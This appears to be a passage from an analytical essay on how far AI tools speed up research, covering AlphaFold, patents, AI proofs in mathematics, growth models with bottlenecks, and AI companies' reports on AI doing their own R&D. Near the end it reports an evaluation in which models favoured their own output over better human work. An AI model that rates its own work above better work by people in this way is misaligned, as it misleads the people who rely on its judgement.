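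Hill and Stein found that experimental work barely changed, though it should have fallen if predictions were replacing experiments. Through early 2024, biologists kept adding structures to the public Protein Data Bank at about the same rate, and leading journals kept publishing them. Over 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of that period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't turn much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, although Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

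Some of this may be habit, because structural biologists have spent years learning to do these experiments. But AlphaFold also misplaces about 10 percent of the amino acids whose positions it predicts with very high confidence. And it usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes with a drug attached.

AlphaFold has changed how biologists determine protein structures experimentally. In X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under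 ten points, and more than half of the starting structures reported for proteins without a similar solved structure were AlphaFold predictions. Within structural biology, AlphaFold has so far mostly been a research tool that makes one step of an existing experiment easier.

AlphaFold seems to have had a larger effect on biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from a curated database in which about 8 percent of proteins already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about these proteins but a lot about the rest. Research on the previously unsolved proteins, not counting papers that report structures, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Before AlphaFold, publications on the two groups grew at similar rates.

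One example concerns how sperm and egg fuse. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, that is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction that her team had had no particular reason to consider. The prediction led them to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, and their experiments supported this.

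The size of the overall effect is less certain than its direction. Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so even after a 40 percent relative rise, the average unsolved protein gets far less attention than the average solved one. If research on unsolved proteins rose by 35 percent, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on them were extra, but only around 2 or 3 percent of the 2024 papers on them cite the main AlphaFold papers. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite AlphaFold. Either most users don't, or something other than AlphaFold explains part of the rise. Still, papers on unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused at least part of the rise.

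Hill and Stein found no clear shift in early drug development towards proteins with previously unsolved structures by 2024. They counted published tests of whether compounds act on particular proteins, but the margins of error are wide and drug companies keep many of these tests private. A shortage of suitable proteins is unlikely to explain the result, since by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. Hill and Stein think a more likely explanation is that biologists must first establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, so knowing its structure is not enough to start drug development. Research linking the previously unsolved proteins to disease has increased, so drug development may follow later.

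Sun, Choi and Yin's *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) studied which proteins experimenters choose. It counted a structure as novel if nobody had already solved a closely similar protein. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change appeared mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold and among proteins that it predicts with confidence. An end to a decline is a modest result, and the 4.4-point figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. But the rival view predicts a shift away from novel structures.

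Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing a project's chance of success with an AI tool by its chance without one. If a tool raises the chance from 80 to 88 percent for a familiar protein and from 10 to 30 percent for an unfamiliar one, the ratios are 1.1 and 3. The unfamiliar protein then becomes relatively more attractive to a scientist who has time for only one project. If the ratio were higher for familiar proteins, scientists would have more reason to return to those. AlphaFold seems to help most with unfamiliar proteins because it learned regularities that also hold for proteins unlike those it trained on. An average over all AI tools, like the one in Hao and colleagues' study, can hide such differences.

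### Patents at companies that adopt AI

Patents show whether companies use AI to extend what they already do or to move into new areas. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) followed 2,600 listed US companies from 2011 to 2021, of which 518 installed AI products such as the machine-learning software TensorFlow. Three years after the first installation, these companies were filing 19.1 percent more patents, relative to companies that had not adopted AI.

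Acharya and colleagues classed a patent as exploitative if at least 80 percent of its citations went to the company's own patents or to work it had cited in the previous five years. They classed it as exploratory if at least 80 percent went elsewhere. After three years, exploitative patents were up by 16.7 percent and exploratory ones by 21.0 percent, which suggests companies were branching out at least as much as they were building on existing work. But in the year-by-year estimates, only exploitative patents showed a clear rise.

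This evidence only weakly supports the rival view, and it has other limits. An installation record doesn't show whether a company's researchers used the software. The adopters also spent more on research and hired more inventors, so AI may not account for all the extra patents. And the data end before ChatGPT's release.

### Proofs of famous open problems

Most of this evidence describes AI from before 2025, and Hao and colleagues leave out mathematics, where AI had some of its most striking successes in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said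 that the proof introduces a completely new construction (reported in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning only helps people repeat what already works. The network had no earlier proofs of the conjecture to copy, and specialists had tried for years without finding one. In terms of the search model, Moshkovitz's remark suggests that the AI was drawing from a different range of results.

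But the remark is about the proof, not the process that found it. A big enough search might turn up a new construction without a new method, just as a breeder can find an outstanding plant without a new way to breed. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September, shows how large these searches can get. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, one agent would need about a century of continuous work to match them.

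Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may mainly have carried out an existing idea very quickly.

A fast search can still be a method of invention if it changes how people do research. Hybrid breeding was such a method, and it also involved testing huge numbers of crosses. In the two mathematics cases, AI agents constructed the argument, which mathematicians used to do themselves, and software could then check it. This changed how the research was done more than AlphaFold changed crystallography. However, people had chosen the questions, and the questions were old. AI companies have good reason to pick famous problems, because solving them attracts attention, so their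 choice is weak evidence about whether AI could also find new questions worth asking.

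## How much a new research tool can speed up progress

A method of invention changes how research is done, but the resulting speedup may be small or slow to arrive. Hybrid breeding gave corn growers only a modest yield advantage at first, and the gain took years to reach every region. A tool may also speed up one step of research enormously while the other steps take as long as before. If ideas in a field keep getting harder to find, researchers may need better and better tools just to maintain their pace.

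### One-time and compounding gains

Economists often study these effects with an idea production function, an equation relating the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, usually measured by the productivity it makes possible, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is how efficiently they work. If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which they produce new ideas. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Past ideas make new ones easier to find if the exponent φ is positive, and harder to find if it is negative.

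Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas lowers this rate, while more research effort raises it. When effort grows at a constant rate n, the two effects balance at a steady growth rate of λn/(1−φ). This formula does not include efficiency, δ, so a one-time improvement in efficiency can't change the long-run growth rate.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes the values λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. With these values, and effort growing by 3 percent a year, steady growth is 3/3 = 1 percent a year. A tool that doubles research efficiency once raises growth to 2 percent. But ideas then accumulate faster, so new ones become harder to find sooner. Growth falls to 1.5 percent after about 14 years and 1.1 percent after about 57, and continues towards 1 percent. The stock of ideas ends up 26 percent larger than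 it would have been without the tool. A tool that raises efficiency tenfold lifts growth to 10 percent, but growth falls back to 2 percent within 20 years, and the stock ends up a little over twice as large as it would have been.

The boost to growth fades, like that of the light bulb in the comparison by Baily and colleagues, unless the tool keeps improving. If research efficiency doubles and then keeps rising by 3 percent a year, growth stays at 2 percent, because efficiency and effort together rise by 6 percent a year and 6/3 = 2. Sustaining that growth requires research efficiency to double again every 23 years.

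The size of the lasting gain also depends on the field. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of about 1/3 for λ/(1−φ) in the economy as a whole, the same as in the example. Its figure for semiconductors is about 5, because chips improved five times as fast as the research workforce grew. With λ = 1, a one-time doubling of research efficiency would eventually make chips 32 times better than they would otherwise have been, compared with 26 percent better in the example. The figure for chips is probably too high, because it assumes that advances elsewhere contributed nothing to the industry's progress.

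### Bottlenecks

A tool rarely speeds up every step of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a tool makes half of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the tool were infinitely fast, the other half of the work would still take 50 days, so the project can never run more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

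Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. About a third of research spending in the United States goes on things other than labour. If AI made the work done by that third infinitely productive, progress would be 1.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law. Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory can then spend the machine budget on 50% more labour, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

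The table extends both calculations to larger shares of research. The last column uses the strength of bottlenecks in Jones's main example.

| Share of research that becomes instantaneous | Maximum speed-up if nothing else changes | Maximum if the money saved goes to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 2 times | 4 times |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 16 times |
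| Nine tenths | 10 times | 100 times |

The last column is too optimistic for work that more money can't speed up. A drug company can pay for more clinical trials, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Even the 2.25 is probably too high for AI, since much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI could do only half of what that money pays for, Jones's figure would fall to 1.44.

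Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. In another of Jones's examples, AI is infinitely good at everything it does. Progress is at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of researchers' tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it takes over nine tenths. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over about half the tasks, however intelligent it is. Fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, would therefore gain more than drug development, where AlphaFold has sped up only one part of a long process.

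These results depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones's main evidence is an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks in all of them, typically about as strong as the one in the example. But that study looked at differences between the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* similarly notes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive. Both examples are good evidence that speeding up one kind of task has limited effects, but they are less informative about a tool that keeps learning to do new kinds.

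The speed-ups in Jones's model also apply only at first. With the values in the earlier example, a one-time speed-up of 2.25 times would eventually leave the stock of ideas just 31 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Jones adds that small increases in growth still matter if they last. If productivity grew 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's level.

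### Giving machines new tasks

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at the tasks they already did. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. They find that in US private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

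They then suppose that machines kept improving at the same rate but took over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have done their old tasks extremely cheaply, but businesses would still have needed people for everything else, and people improve slowly.

The 87 percent is a rough figure from a preliminary draft of March 2026. It ranges from 57 to 134 percent depending on how easily one task can substitute for another (above 100 percent, productivity would have fallen). Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many were automated in each decade. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The estimate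 also covers all of private business, of which research is a small part. Still, it suggests that a tool that can take on new tasks is worth much more than one that only gets better at its old ones.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then. The two sides disagree partly about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks, which data on past automation can't settle.

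### Research that relies more on capital

Even a tool that eventually stops improving can raise long-run growth if it makes research rely more on capital. The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, but a growing economy can keep buying more computers. If computers do more of the research, faster growth pays for more computers, which help produce more ideas and raise growth again.

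In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson looked for this shift in deep-learning research. They collected data on 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how much progress depended on computing power and how much on the research team's skill. Their results imply that a team building such models should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. In most US science and engineering, capital accounts for less than 20 percent of research spending.

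If all research came to rely on capital this much, they calculate, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, from an average of 1.2 percent since 1948. The finding about capital is stronger than the growth forecast. In their model, steady growth is

(a + b)n/(1 − a − φ),

where a and b are the percentage gains in the rate of progress from 1 percent more computing and 1 percent more skilled labour. Their forecast takes b = 0.4 from earlier research, but their own estimates for computer vision are 0.28 to 0.30. If both a and b come from their main estimates, the formula gives only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. They also assume φ = 0.5, so that past ideas make new ones easier to find, whereas Jones and Tonetti use −2.

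Computer vision may also be unusual. It has plenty of labelled data, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that extra computing may help less where data are scarce. Researchers can also test a vision model on a computer, whereas a new drug or material needs physical experiments.

### When a method helps improve itself

AI can do some of the research that produces better AI, so it could speed up its own improvement, whereas hybrid corn could not take over the breeders' work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out when this would make growth accelerate.

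They first consider research in which every task is essential and people still do some of them. If φ is below 1, automating some tasks once raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate, just like the one-time doubling of efficiency. Growth stays higher if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, because the same researchers can concentrate on ever fewer tasks. With bottlenecks as strong as in Benjamin Jones's example, automating 1.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year would provide the 3 percent compounding gain that holds growth at 2 percent.

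For growth to keep accelerating in this model, AI has to take over every research task. If tasks can replace one another more easily, a large enough share is sufficient. Even then, acceleration depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and research effort rises in proportion to how good the AI is. R then grows along with A, and the idea production function becomes

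dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ).

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows if it is less. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, making the AI twice as good cuts its growth rate to a quarter, because the extra research effort doesn't offset how much harder new ideas are to find. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by 41 percent each time the AI becomes twice as good.

The condition is the same as λ/(1−φ) being greater than 1. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of this ratio, and the one for the whole economy, 1/3, is far too low to meet the condition. If AI automated all research but people were still essential in production, long-run growth would only rise from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. There could still be a large temporary surge. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early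 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

The estimate for AI software is above 1. The computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved every year, and the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency. If this pattern continued after AI took over the research, software could improve at an accelerating rate even without better chips. However, the calculation attributes all of the improvement to researchers, when some of it came from other inputs and from advances in other fields. AI companies may also need new data about how people do their work, which would accumulate only as fast as people use AI.

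Aghion and colleagues raise two further objections. They suggest that AI may be better at finding ideas but doesn't change which ideas are there to be found, so good ones could still run out. Physical limits may also hold back essential tasks. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement.

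### What AI companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same filing.

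Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

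The October report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark, which doesn't measure the effect. But a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. The extra computing power and investment could also have kept progress steady, and the index can't separate these causes.

Anthropic's 26 percent is compatible with Google DeepMind's report, because a share of work done does not measure speed-up. Suppose the work that Claude led would otherwise have taken 26 percent of Anthropic's research time. If Claude did it instantly and nothing else changed, research would run 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as people do, or people spent the time they saved checking its work, research would be no faster. The code figures don't measure speed-up either, since researchers also have to choose experiments,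 wait for them to run and interpret the results. A share can also understate AI's effect. If a model's advice leads a researcher to drop a hopeless project after a week, the project still counts as the researcher's work.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If researchers at AI companies have to make these judgements themselves, that could become the bottleneck as AI takes over more of their other work. But Epoch AI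 mostly analyses AI and doesn't build it, so its tasks may not be typical of research at those companies.

A more direct test would compare how long similar teams take to reach the same result with and without AI. Until companies publish such comparisons, the trend in Anthropic's share may be more informative than its current level. If nothing else changes, AI can make research at most 1.35 times as fast when it does 26 percent of the work, 4 times as fast at 75 percent, and 10 times as fast at 90 percent. AI could therefore do a large and growing share of a company's research for some time before progress clearly sped up.
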